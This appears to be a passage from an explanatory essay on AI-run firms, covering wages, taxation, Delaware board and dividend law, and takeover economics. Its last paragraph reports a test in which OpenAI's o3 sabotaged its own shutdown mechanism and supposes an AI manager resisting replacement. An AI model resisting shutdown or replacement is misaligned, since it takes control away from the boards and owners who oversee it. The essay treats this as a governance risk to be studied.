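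People might also keep earning wages. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* argues that even a mild preference for services from other people could keep labour's share of income high. The number of machines can keep growing, but the number of human workers is limited by the population. Once machine-made goods are plentiful enough, doubling their quantity more than halves the value of an additional one, so people spend less on them in total and more on human services. If people's wages covered their consumption, they wouldn't have to spend their wealth, and their share of ownership need not fall.

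But this preference affects only what people buy. In a Dwarkesh Podcast interview with Imas and Phil Trammell, the interviewer raised the possibility that people would keep buying goods from the machine economy while machines bought nothing from people, so the human economy's share would keep shrinking. Imas replied that individual economists' forecasts on such questions may not be very useful.

Governments could also tax firms that reinvest everything, and give the revenue to people. If firms without human owners earn a 10% return, a yearly tax of 3% on their wealth would slow their growth to 7%, the same rate at which people's own wealth grows.

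Weak consumer demand would therefore not necessarily stop AI-run firms from growing. But owners who want to consume someday have no reason to let a firm build machines forever. The endless growth Sharma describes requires owners willing to wait indefinitely, or managers whose owners can't stop them, as in Critch's production web.

### Who could dismiss an AI manager?

Company law still puts people in charge. In Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, a board of directors manages each company or directs its management. The Delaware Code's *§ 141. Board of directors* requires every director to be a natural person, which rules out an AI. The board can let an AI make nearly all the decisions, but it can withdraw that power later.

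Delaware's law doesn't explicitly require officers, such as the chief executive, to be human. A bill in Ohio would go further than Delaware's law by voiding any appointment of an AI as an officer, director or manager. The bill is still in a House committee, according to the Ohio General Assembly's *Declare A.I. systems nonsentient; prohibit legal personhood*.

Shareholders who want to dismiss an AI manager have to go through the board. In Delaware, the holders of a majority of the voting shares can normally remove directors without giving a reason. If directors serve staggered terms, shareholders usually need a cause, such as misconduct. Some shareholders cannot vote, because the Delaware Code's *§ 151. Classes and series of stock* lets companies issue shares without voting rights.

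Shareholders have even less power to demand a payout. Under Delaware law as of January 2026, reproduced by FindLaw, directors "may" pay dividends out of surplus or recent profit. Open Casebook's *DGCL Sec. 170* explains that ordinary shareholders have no right to dividends, although investors buying preferred shares can negotiate a contractual right to them. If an AI manager recommends retaining all the profit and the board agrees, the other shareholders can only sell their shares or try to elect a different board.

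Shareholders have these same powers over human managers, and Berle and Means explained why scattered shareholders seldom use them. AI could make them harder to use. Patel expects AI managers to know everything about the company while shareholders still know "roughly nothing". Delaware law also protects directors who rely in good faith on the company's records, and in an AI-run company the AI would write most of those records.

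Replacing the manager could also be more disruptive. When a board dismisses a human chief executive, thousands of employees who know the business remain. If copies of one AI do all the work, dismissing that AI removes the whole workforce at once, unless the board can keep the software and change its instructions.

On the other hand, AI could make takeovers cheaper. A raider with good AI managers could copy them into the company it bought and spend less on reorganizing it. In the earlier example, a takeover cost $23.4 million and human managers could safely grow the bakery chain by 7% a year. With the weaker penalty for growth, AI managers could safely grow it by 8.4% at the same takeover cost. If copying managers cut that cost to $7.8 million, the chain's AI managers would have to slow growth to about 7.7%, still well above the 5.9% that owners prefer.

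The threat of a takeover restrains Marris's managers because they fear losing their jobs. An AI that didn't mind being replaced would ignore the threat, so owners would benefit only once a takeover had happened. An AI that did mind might resist being replaced. Arbel and colleagues cite a 2025 test by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its own shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. A board's legal right to dismiss an AI manager is of little use unless someone also controls the computers it runs on and the company's bank accounts.
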